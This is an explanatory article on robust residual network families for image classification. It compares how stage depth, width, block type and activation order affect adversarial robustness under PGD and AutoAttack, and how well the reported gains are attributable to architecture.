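# Robust residual network families built from architecture ablations, and how well their gains have held up

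## What are robust residual networks, and how is their robustness measured?

A residual network is a convolutional neural network, used mostly to classify images, in which each short group of layers computes a correction and adds it to the group's input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design, which became a standard architecture in computer vision. Like other neural image classifiers, residual networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered enough to make the network misclassify them but so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Robust residual networks are built and trained to resist such alterations.

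Most work on robustness has focused on training methods, mainly adversarial training. This means training a network on inputs perturbed, within a fixed limit, to maximise its loss (the number that measures how wrong its answers are). Researchers usually kept an existing architecture, most often the wide residual network, a design from 2016. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups studied the architecture instead. They adversarially trained hundreds of networks, changed one design choice at a time, and combined the best choices into new families: WRN-34-R, RobustResNet, RobArch and the RaResNet/RaWRN models. Each family was reported to be more robust, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the architecture, because size and training method often changed too.

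### From stem to classifier

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, typically 3×3, across its input. At each position it combines all the input channels into one number for each output channel. A channel is a map of where in the image a learned feature appears, and the number of channels is the layer's width. Adding layers makes a network deeper, but before 2015, adding too many made it worse. Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The deeper network had the higher error, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its error was also higher on the training images, so overfitting could not explain the gap. A 34-layer network could in principle copy the 18-layer one and have the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not produce that solution.

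Residual networks make it easy for a block of layers to pass its input through unchanged. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute, the block outputs F(x) + x. The path that carries x around the layers is called the shortcut. When the block's weights are near zero, its output is close to x, so training only has to learn useful changes to the input. Adding shortcuts, which required no extra parameters, reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for its 18-layer counterpart.

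RobArch and RaResNet both start from ResNet-50. Its first part, the stem, is a 7×7 convolution with 64 channels followed by a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Both layers halve the resolution, so a 224×224 image becomes a 56×56 map. The map then passes through four stages, which are groups of consecutive blocks that work at one resolution. The stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, at resolutions of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. When the resolution halves between stages, the number of channels doubles, a rule that He and colleagues adopted to keep the computation per layer constant. The classifier then averages each of the final 2,048 channels over the image, and one fully connected layer turns the averages into scores for the 1,000 classes.

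Networks for CIFAR-10 are simpler. The dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and the images are only 32×32 pixels, so they need little downsampling. The stem is a single 3×3 convolution, followed by three stages at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8.

### Blocks, and the order of operations inside them

The basic block has two 3×3 convolutions of equal width. The bottleneck block has three convolutions: a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 layer that operates on the reduced channels, and a 1×1 layer that restores the original number. He and colleagues adopted it to limit the computation that deeper networks require. An inverted bottleneck does the opposite, with more channels in the middle than at the ends. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) observed in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that work on robustness had rarely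 used either bottleneck, although both had done well in ordinary image classification.

Each convolution comes with batch normalisation, which rescales every channel to a standard mean and spread, and an activation function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the original, post-activation order, the convolution comes first, then normalisation, then ReLU, but the block's last ReLU acts after the shortcut is added, on the sum F(x) + x. The pre-activation order puts normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, so the sum passes to the next block unchanged. A follow-up study, *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), found pre-activation consistently better in ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset with 100 classes). The benefit appeared only when both operations moved, and moving ReLU alone left accuracy about the same.

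### The WRN name, and two ways of counting size

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, argued that residual networks had become too deep and too thin. They kept the basic block in pre-activation order and multiplied the channels by a factor k, giving stage widths of 16k, 32k and 64k. In the name WRN-d-k, d is the number of convolutional layers and k is the widening factor. WRN-34-10, for example, has 30 convolutional layers in its blocks (three stages of five blocks, with two convolutions each) and four others that are present at any depth, including the stem. Parameters and computation grow with the square of k because widening increases both the input and output channels of a layer. At a depth of 40, k values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters.

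Model size, or capacity, can mean the number of parameters or the number of FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed to process one image. The counts here follow He et al. in treating a multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counting by hand shows why the two measures diverge.

A basic block with 64 channels has two convolutions of 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights each, or 73,728 in all. A bottleneck block with 256 channels at its ends and 64 in the middle has 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights in the first layer, 36,864 in the second and 16,384 in the third, or 69,632 in all. The bottleneck block therefore carries four times as many channels between blocks with slightly fewer weights. A basic block with 256 channels would need 1,179,648 weights.

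A convolution applies each of its weights once at every position of its output map. In the first stage of an ImageNet network, the map has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so the 64-channel basic block requires about 231 million operations (FLOPs). In the last stage, the corresponding block has 512 channels and 4,718,592 weights, 64 times as many as the early block, but its map has only 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so it requires exactly the same number of operations.

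The same count for a whole WRN-28-10, the smallest of the usual baselines on CIFAR-10, comes out as follows.

| Stage | Resolution | Channels | Convolution weights | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 1.6 million | 1.7 billion |
| 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 7.0 million | 1.8 billion |
| 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 27.9 million | 1.8 billion |

The totals closely match the 36.5 million parameters and 5.20 billion FLOPs that Huang, Lu and colleagues give for this network. Stage 3 holds about three quarters of the weights but accounts for only about a third of the computation. Moving one ordinary block from stage 3 to stage 1 would remove almost seven million parameters without changing the amount of computation. A network may therefore be "twice as compact" because of where its blocks are placed, without necessarily running any faster.

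### Adversarial training

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, write adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathbb{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the weights of the network f, x is an image from the dataset with correct label y, and L is the loss. The inner part is a search for the altered image x′ with the highest loss under the current weights, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The subscript ∞ denotes the max-norm, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. On a 0 to 255 scale, a limit ε of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value independently, up or down, by as much as eight levels.

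No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x'_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x'_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta, x'_k, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Wang and colleagues trained with ten steps of 2/255 each. Four such steps can move a value from the original to the edge of the permitted range, which leaves six for corrections. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten-step training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary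 training.

That multi-step procedure is Standard-AT. Its variants mostly change the loss. To balance accuracy on clean images against robustness, TRADES adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions of an image. MART gives special weight to training images that the network misclassifies even without alteration.

Fast-AT shortens training by replacing PGD with a single gradient step and adding a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that it can train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 15 passes over the data and under 13 hours, although the result is less robust than with Standard-AT. Fast-AT also risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly learns to resist only the single-step attack. Training loss drops and training accuracy jumps, but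 robustness to multi-step attacks collapses. Architecture affects this risk. When Peng and colleagues made networks progressively deeper and narrower at a fixed number of parameters, catastrophic overfitting eventually occurred. A design may therefore rank low in a search that uses Fast-AT because it triggers catastrophic overfitting, regardless of how robust it would be under Standard-AT.

### Attacks, accuracies and the leaderboard

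A defended network's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Robust accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing the attack. PGD-20, a 20-step attack, takes little compute and is common in architecture searches. The standard measure for final results is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Three are white-box attacks, which use the network's weights and gradients, and one is a black-box attack, which uses only its outputs. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Even then, the result is an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

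With ordinary training, Zagoruyko and Komodakis's WRN-28-10 reached a test error of 4.17% on CIFAR-10, or about 96% accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained the same architecture with TRADES and obtained 84.62% clean accuracy, 55.90% under PGD-20 and 51.66% under AutoAttack. Training for robustness therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eleven percentage points, and the model still misclassified nearly half the test images under AutoAttack.

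The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained the same architecture, WRN-34-12, with both TRADES and MART. MART was more accurate than TRADES under PGD-20 (57.95% vs. 56.01%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (51.21% vs. 51.83%). Differences of about a percentage point in PGD accuracy are therefore weak evidence about AutoAttack accuracy, and most of the searches behind the new families relied on PGD or similar single attacks.

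RobustBench is the public leaderboard that ranks defended models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The two settings relevant here limit the max-norm of the perturbation to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Scores from the two settings are not comparable, because the limit is half as large on ImageNet but the network has to choose among a hundred times as many classes.

### The four families

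The RobArch group introduced the last of the four families in *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), where they set out to reconcile earlier findings about architecture. The table lists all four by date.

| Family | Study | Date | Dataset of the main search | Networks trained | Measure of size held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R | Huang, Wang and colleagues | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 125 depth settings, plus smaller sweeps of width | None in the search; parameters roughly matched in the final comparison |
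| RobustResNet | Huang, Lu and colleagues | December 2022 | CIFAR-10, with checks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | Over 1,200 | FLOPs, at budgets from 5 to 40 billion |
| RobArch | Peng and colleagues | January 2023 | ImageNet | Over 150 | Parameters, about 26 million |
| RaResNet, RaWRN | Peng and colleagues | August 2023 | ImageNet, with tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Random sample of networks with three to six stages, plus single changes to ResNet-50 | Parameters, about 26 million |

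Huang, Lu and colleagues matched FLOPs when they balanced depth against width and when they compared finished networks, but they let model size vary in their first sweeps, over 343 depth settings and 512 width settings, as the 2021 search had. The ImageNet models in the last two rows of the table are almost certainly the same networks under different names. The three in *Robust Principles* have the same parameter counts as the three RobArch models, and the same AutoAttack accuracies to the second decimal, so their ImageNet results count as one piece of evidence.

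### The attribution problem

A leaderboard rank reflects a model's architecture, size and training together, so the rank alone cannot separate their contributions. According to Huang, Lu and colleagues, RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on 20 December 2022. It used a different block from a wide residual network and divided depth and width differently among its stages. The six entries above it used networks with at least 250 million more parameters. Its score also depended on a long training recipe, with 400 passes over the data, weight averaging during training and 500,000 additional images, whereas the group's baseline recipe made 100 passes over CIFAR-10 alone.

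Robust accuracy often peaks before training ends, so a network's measured robustness depends on which saved version is evaluated. For WRN-34-12 trained with TRADES, Huang, Wang and colleagues measured 48.48% accuracy under AutoAttack for the final version and 51.83% for the version with the best PGD-20 score. That difference of 3.35 percentage points exceeds the gain of 1 to 3 points that they report for their architecture. They applied the same selection rule to both networks they compared, so this choice does not bias their own comparison, but it could bias comparisons between entries from different groups, which may use different rules.

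Size is the other confounder, because added capacity alone can improve robustness. Peng and colleagues objected in *RobArch* that earlier studies had left capacity unconstrained, so they fixed the number of parameters. However, as the hand count above shows, a network that shifts width from its last stage to its first two can have as many parameters as another network and still do far more arithmetic on every image.

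## How should depth and width be divided among the stages?

A standard wide residual network has the same number of blocks and the same widening factor in every stage. ResNet-50 divides its blocks less evenly, but the last stage holds most of the parameters in both designs, which come from work on ordinary training. The four searches behind the new families all found better divisions for adversarial training, each with a smaller last stage. They differ on whether the rest of the network should be wide or deep, and on how to express the balance as a rule.

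### Shrinking the last stage

Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each of its three stages (5-5-5). They varied the number of blocks in each stage among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, giving 125 networks. They trained all of them on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and measured accuracy under PGD-20. Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million, and robust accuracy varied by around six percentage points among those with about 20 million. The best network, 9-7-1, reached about 54%, compared with about 52% for the standard 5-5-5, which ranked 45th. The top five networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage.

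The group then changed one stage at a time, keeping the other two at five blocks. Removing blocks from stage 1 or stage 2 lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from stage 3 raised it. This makes it unlikely that 9-7-1 ranked first by luck, although the exact order of the top networks is less certain. The group ranked its networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, and the best of 125 scores will usually be slightly too high. Scores also vary between repeated runs. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained WRN-34-10 three times at each of several settings and reported spreads of up to 0.8 points either way.

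The winning network, 9-7-1, has 22.2 million parameters, about half as many as WRN-34-10, but it needs more computation. By a hand count, it takes about 7.6 billion operations per image, against 6.7 billion for WRN-34-10. This is because an ordinary block in this design needs about 0.47 billion operations in any stage, and 9-7-1 has 17 blocks instead of 15.

Adjusting width gave a solution that needs less computation. Huang, Wang and colleagues did not test the full grid of widths. They varied the widening factor of one stage at a time between 2 and 10, with the other two at 10. Narrowing stage 1 or stage 2 from 10 to 4 reduced robustness. Narrowing stage 3 to 4 raised it to about the level of 9-7-1, with 17.05 million parameters and, by the same hand count, about 4.8 billion operations. The stages of this network, width 10-10-4, have 160, 320 and 256 channels, which breaks the old rule that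 channels should double when the resolution halves. Narrowing stage 3 further, to 2, reduced robustness, and removing the stage lowered it by two points relative to the standard network.

To build WRN-34-R, the group multiplied all three widening factors of 10-10-4 by a common scale.

| Scale | Widening factors | Parameters | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 million | 50.90% |
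| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.27 million | 54.07% |
| 1 | 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.33 million | 55.33% |
| 2 | 20-20-8 | 68.12 million | 55.35% |

WRN-34-R, the network in the last row, has four times the parameters of 10-10-4 but is only 0.36 points more robust, so most of the improvement over WRN-34-10 came from narrowing the last stage. The half-scale version of 10-10-4 beats WRN-34-10 with less than a tenth of its parameters.

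A larger search supports the same conclusion under a different loss. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with TRADES and tried seven depths per stage, from 2 to 11 blocks, and eight widening factors, from 4 to 20, for a total of 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. They too found no substantial correlation between a network's total depth or width and its robustness. They then grouped the networks by total depth, ranked each group by robustness, and averaged how the top networks divided their blocks. They did the same for width. The average ratios were 2:2:1 for blocks and 2:2.5:1 for widening factors. Because one unit of widening means 16, 32 and 64 channels in the three stages, the second ratio amounts to 2:5:4 in channels, which makes the middle stage the widest, compared with 1:2:4 in a standard network. The least robust networks in the depth ranking had most of their blocks in stage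 3.

For *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues sampled 36 depth settings with three to six stages and roughly as many parameters as ResNet-50, and trained the networks on ImageNet with Fast-AT. Networks with three and four stages were about equally robust, but those with four needed much less computation. Networks with five stages did clearly worse, as did the one with six. They tested only one six-stage network because even one block per stage exceeded the budget by 1.83 million parameters. The best four-stage networks had more blocks in each successive stage up to the third and then very few in the last. The best of all had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD with a limit of 4/255 was 33.33%, compared with 30.43% for ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy was 57.35%, compared with 56.09%.

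The exchange of blocks leaves the parameter count almost unchanged. Having two fewer blocks in the last stage removes 8.9 million weights, and having thirteen more in the earlier stages adds 9.1 million. The eleven extra blocks overall, at about 218 million operations each, add 2.4 billion operations to the roughly four billion of ResNet-50. The gain of 2.9 points therefore requires about 60% more computation.

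Peng and colleagues also got better results at a fixed parameter count by shifting width to earlier stages. Accuracy was 32.04% when channels grew by a factor of 1.5 per stage instead of 2. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet, with the same training method and perturbation limit. They narrowed the last stage of ResNet-50 to 40% of its width and widened the whole network to restore the parameter count, but accuracy rose only from 30.48% to 31.14%. In these two closely matched tests, moving blocks into the middle of the network raised accuracy about four times as much as narrowing the last stage.

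### Does the Lipschitz bound explain the result?

Huang, Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on the Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In other words, it is the greatest rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. If L is small, an attacker with a limited perturbation can't move the class scores very far.

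To bound L, one can multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so only the weights matter. The greatest stretch of a weight matrix is its spectral norm. If the entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation σ, the expected spectral norm of a matrix connecting h inputs to h′ outputs is at most (√h + √h′)σ. For a fully connected network with n layers of sizes h₀ to hₙ, the group therefore states the bound

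$$L \;\le\; \big(\sqrt{h_0}+\sqrt{h_1}\big)\sigma_1 \times \big(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\big)\sigma_2 \times \cdots \times \big(\sqrt{h_{n-1}}+\sqrt{h_n}\big)\sigma_n$$

A convolutional layer with c channels going in, c′ channels coming out, an m×m map and a k×k kernel contributes the factor

$$\left(m\sqrt{c}+(m-k+1)\sqrt{c'}\right)\sigma$$

The bound grows with the square root of the width and, since the factors multiply, exponentially with depth. The group concludes that adversarial training needs capacity, but that a wider or deeper network can be more sensitive to perturbations. Cutting the last stage is supposed to strike a better balance between capacity and sensitivity.

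Nothing in the bound is specific to the last stage. A 3×3 layer in the interior of a stage, where c and c′ are equal, has a factor of √c(2m − 2)σ. Cutting the width to 40% multiplies that factor by √0.4, or about 0.63, in any stage. For depth, the bound conflicts with the experiments, in which removing a block from stage 1 made the network less robust. If σ is the same everywhere, a layer of WRN-34-10 contributes √160 × 62σ ≈ 784σ in stage 1 and √640 × 14σ ≈ 354σ in stage 3, so removing a block from stage 1 should reduce sensitivity more than removing one from stage 3.

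WRN-34-R itself is another awkward case for the bound. The group's baseline was WRN-34-12, a plain network with a similar parameter count. Relative to that baseline, WRN-34-R raises the widening factor from 12 to 20 in the first two stages, which have 20 convolutional layers in total, and lowers it from 12 to 8 in the ten layers of the last stage. With σ held equal and the layers at stage boundaries ignored, these changes multiply the bound by (5/3)¹⁰ × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 22, even though the group measured a lower sensitivity for WRN-34-R.

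The formula also may not apply to trained networks. The group supports the Gaussian assumption with plots of the weights in three convolutions of one trained WRN-34-10. But a bell-shaped distribution doesn't show that the weights are independent, and training creates correlated weights that can stretch particular inputs far more than a random matrix would. The product of the actual spectral norms would still be an upper bound for these layers, but the formula in σ might not be. The formula also omits the rescaling by batch normalisation. Even a valid upper bound can be far above the sensitivity of any particular network.

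The role of width is especially doubtful, because σ normally depends on it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set several bounds side by side for fully connected networks with L layers of equal width m. (L now stands for depth.) They used an initialisation from the theory of neural tangent kernels, which describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Under it, the weights in a hidden layer have variance 2/m, and they converted the bound of Huang, Wang and colleagues to

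$$2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt{m}$$

A hidden layer contributes (√m + √m) × √(2/m) = 2√2, so its width cancels out. The remaining √m comes from the output layer, whose weights do not shrink as the network widens. The dependence on depth is still exponential, but widening a hidden layer no longer adds the penalty implied by the original formula.

Zhu and colleagues' own bound, for a network with o outputs, is

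$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{o}}\,e^{-m/L^3}+1$$

The bound limits the average change in output under a small random perturbation, relative to the size of that perturbation. As width increases, the bound rises, then falls, and finally settles at a constant. Taken literally, it peaks at a width of m = L³/2, where L is the number of layers. That is 500 units for ten layers but almost 20,000 for 34. The formula omits constants, so these numbers are rough, but a network as deep as WRN-34 would be below the peak, where extra width makes the bound worse.

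Depth can help or hurt, depending on how the weights are initialised. Under the initialisation above, and under He initialisation, the most common choice with ReLU, the bound gets worse polynomially with depth. Under the older LeCun initialisation, it improves exponentially, by a factor of about 0.71 per layer. But ReLU then halves the energy of the signal at every layer, so part of the apparent robustness comes from the network responding weakly to any input. Zhu and colleagues also warn that deep networks initialised this way become hard to train.

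Their experiments, mostly on fully connected networks of two to ten layers and without adversarial training, followed the predicted pattern. But they concern random perturbations, while robust accuracy depends on what a deliberate attacker can find. The theory also gives all hidden layers the same width, so it can't be used to decide which stage should be smaller. It does show that wider and deeper networks aren't always more sensitive.

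The better evidence about the last stage is empirical. Huang, Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity by running PGD-20 on every test image, dividing the change in the output by the change in the input, and averaging the results. Reducing the depth or width of stage 3 lowered sensitivity. Narrowing stage 1 lowered it within that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing stage 2 lowered it for the whole network but improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, so lower sensitivity isn't enough to improve accuracy. WRN-34-R was more sensitive than WRN-34-12 through the first two stages but less sensitive at the output. The group conjectures that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. The measurements are consistent with this conjecture, but the group's theorem doesn't imply it.

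### Trading width for depth

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested whether making the last stage both shallower and narrower helps more than either change alone. They crossed their five best depth settings with five widths for the last stage, but none of the 25 networks was more robust than the one that changed only the width, to 10-10-4. One likely reason is that both changes remove capacity from the same stage. A network with depth 5-5-1 and width 10-10-2, for instance, had 70% fewer parameters than WRN-34-10 but was no more robust, at about 52%. All 25 networks kept a widening factor of 10 in the first two stages, so the experiment didn't test whether those stages should be narrower and deeper.

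Huang, Lu and colleagues did test it, and the result was their compound rule, RobustScaling. They fixed the number of operations and kept the two stage ratios from their earlier sweeps. The remaining choice was how to split the budget between depth and width, which they expressed as a depth share:

$$r_D = \frac{\sum D_i}{\sum D_i + \sum W_i}$$

The depth share of a network is ΣDᵢ / (ΣDᵢ + ΣWᵢ), where Dᵢ is the number of blocks in stage i and Wᵢ is its widening factor. Tests at several budgets varied this share from 0.3 to 0.95. Robust accuracy rose until the share reached about 0.7 and then dropped rapidly. WRN-34-10 has 15 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30, so its share is 0.33.

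The smallest of their four settings, A1, has a budget of five billion operations, with depths 14-14-7 and widths 5-7-3. The depths sum to 35 and the widths to 15, so depth's share of the total is 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. The stage ratios hold only approximately because the widening factors are whole numbers (exact proportions would give 6-7.5-3). A1 has two more blocks than WRN-70-16 but needs about one eighth of the operations, and it was more robust even with the ordinary basic block. For small networks, the group reports that the compound rule was about two points better than scaling depth alone and one point better than scaling width alone.

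The figure of 0.7 depends on a convention, because the formula adds blocks to widening factors, and a widening factor is relative to a chosen base width. Zagoruyko and Komodakis started from 16 channels in the first stage. If they had started from 8, the same A1 network would have widening factors 10-14-6 and a share of 35/65, or 0.54. The rule therefore applies only to three-stage networks with these base widths, and anyone using a different skeleton would have to find the best share again.

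Peng and colleagues reached a similar preference on ImageNet. In the *RobArch* experiment that ended in catastrophic overfitting, they kept the proportions of D-5-8-13-1 while making the networks deeper and narrower. Robustness generally improved until the overfitting occurred. The deeper of the two best networks scored 0.10 points higher at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255 but 0.49 points lower at 8/255, which they interpreted as a sign of unstable training. Deeper networks might be trainable with a multi-step method.

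In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues looked for a rule that would work for any number of stages. They defined the width-depth ratio of a network with n stages as

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\cdots+\frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\right)$$

In this formula Wᵢ is the actual number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage i, not a widening factor. The sum leaves out the last stage, since earlier work had already shown that shrinking it helps. For ResNet-50 the ratio is

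$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\right)=32$$

The group randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, at most 60 blocks per stage and at most 1,000 channels, and trained them with Fast-AT. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to fall as the width-to-depth ratio rose, although training became unstable at ratios close to zero. The group then took the top 10% of networks at each of three perturbation limits and used their overlap to identify an optimal range of 7.5 to 13.5, far below the ratio of ResNet-50.

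### Where the four rules agree

Applying all the measures to the same networks makes the rules easier to compare. The values below come from hand counts based on the published settings. The channels are those of the 3×3 convolutions, and A1 has basic blocks.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | Last stage's share of block weights | Depth share | Width-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
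| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 160-320-640 | 76% | 0.33 | 48 |
| Best depth setting | 9-7-1 | 160-320-640 | 26% | 0.36 | 32 |
| Best width setting | 5-5-5 | 160-320-256 | 36% | 0.38 | 48 |
| WRN-34-R | 5-5-5 | 320-640-512 | 36% | 0.24 | 96 |
| RobustScaling A1 | 14-14-7 | 80-224-192 | 25% | 0.70 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 3-4-6-3 | 64-128-256-512 | 64% | – | 32 |
| *RobArch* depth setting | 5-8-13-1 | 64-128-256-512 | 26% | – | 16 |

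The most consistent result is that the redesigned networks have a smaller last stage. It holds between 25% and 36% of their weights, compared with between 64% and 76% in the two default networks. Three of the redesigns have about a quarter of their weights there, but that share isn't necessarily optimal, because two of those three have only one block in the last stage and could hardly go lower. The last stage's share fell on two datasets, with different blocks and losses, and whether the researchers held parameters, operations or neither constant.

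The studies also largely agree that networks should be deeper and narrower than the defaults. With basic blocks, all four RobustScaling settings have width-depth ratios between 10.9 and 11.8, inside the range that Peng and colleagues later found on ImageNet with a different kind of block and a different measure of size. However, the finished RobustResNets have twice as many channels in most of their 3×3 convolutions, which raises their ratios to around 22, outside the range. The *RobArch* setting is also slightly outside, at 16, when it keeps the channels of ResNet-50. The range is therefore better read as a general direction than as strict limits.

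WRN-34-R doesn't fit this pattern. It is as deep as WRN-34-10 and twice as wide in the first two stages, so its depth share is lower than the default's and its width-depth ratio is twice as high. It was more robust than WRN-34-12, although by either rule it should be a poor design. Its advantage probably comes from the last stage, which the width-depth ratio excludes. This exclusion is also why WRN-34-10 and the more robust 10-10-4 have identical ratios. Averaging also hides differences among the other stages. For example, three stages with ratios of 2, 2 and 26 have the same mean as three with ratios of 10.

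The rules also differ on which of the earlier stages should have the most blocks. On CIFAR-10, the best depth setting in the 2021 grid had the most blocks in stage 1, while RobustScaling gives stages 1 and 2 the same number. On ImageNet, *RobArch* has the fewest in stage 1 and the most in stage 3. These networks differ in image resolution, number of stages and type of block, and no single experiment separates the effects of the three.

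The preference for narrow networks is also open to doubt. Wu and colleagues point out that a prediction is robust only if it is correct and stable, meaning that no permitted perturbation changes it. When they trained WRN-34 networks using TRADES with its usual penalty weight of 6, raising the widening factor from 1 to 10 increased clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but reduced the share of stable predictions from 69.3% to 67.3%. Wider networks needed a larger penalty to counteract this reduction.

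| Training method | Penalty weight | PGD-20 accuracy, WRN-34-5 | PGD-20 accuracy, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 6 (usual) | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| TRADES | 12 | 55.61% | 55.98% |
| TRADES | 18 | 55.43% | 56.43% |
| Adversarial training | 1 (usual) | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 54.10% | 55.78% |

The narrower network does better at the usual weights but falls behind the wider one at larger weights. Both CIFAR-10 searches used the usual weights. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained with standard adversarial training, and Huang, Lu and colleagues with TRADES at a weight of 6. Each search used the same recipe for all its networks, but that recipe probably suited the narrower ones better. Retuning the TRADES weight improved WRN-34-10 by 2.25 points, about as much as the best depth setting gained in the 2021 grid.

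Retuning takes a lot of compute, which helps explain why large searches avoid it. Wu and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours to try six weights on WRN-34-10 alone. They also widened all stages together, so their result gives little reason to doubt the small last stage. But it does mean that a depth share of 0.7 is the best split for TRADES at a weight of 6, and that a wider one might be better with a stronger penalty.

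## Which residual block is most robust, and what do pre-activation and bottlenecks contribute?

A wide residual network repeats the basic block in pre-activation order, while ResNet-50 repeats the bottleneck block in the original, post-activation order. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared these and other blocks on CIFAR-10. Their networks ranged in size from that of WRN-28-10 (four blocks per stage, widening factor 10) to that of WRN-70-16 (eleven blocks per stage, widening factor 16). All three stages had the same depth and widening factor, so at any given size only the block changed.

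The group trained these networks with its baseline TRADES recipe, repeated each experiment several times, and tested the trained networks with PGD-20 and CW-40. CW-40 is a 40-step version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which replaces the usual loss with one based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. It usually causes more errors than PGD-20.

### Pre-activation matters most for the basic block

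The basic block was sensitive to the order of operations, and pre-activation made it substantially more robust. The bottleneck and inverted bottleneck blocks were about equally robust in either order. Pre-activation still helped slightly in large networks with bottlenecks and in small networks with inverted bottlenecks, so the group recommends it in general.

This finding cannot explain an advantage over wide residual networks, which already use pre-activation. It matters more for networks such as ResNet-18, whose standard basic blocks use post-activation. It also suggests that RobArch lost little by keeping the post-activation order of ResNet-50, since RobArch uses bottleneck blocks, although none of these studies compared the two orders on ImageNet.

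It is unclear why pre-activation helps the basic block so much more than the bottleneck. The usual rationale for pre-activation, that it improves gradient flow and makes training more stable, also applies to bottlenecks. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training that uses both ResNet-18 and its pre-activation version, gives the same rationale. Huang, Lu and colleagues offer no mechanism and describe their findings as empirical.

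Other evidence is indirect. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained several hand-designed networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Among networks with similar parameter counts, DenseNet-121 did best, with 56.22% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 53.58% for ResNet-18. DenseNet uses pre-activation, but it also differs from ResNet-18 in its depth and connections, with each layer receiving the outputs of all earlier layers in its stage. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of pre-activation.

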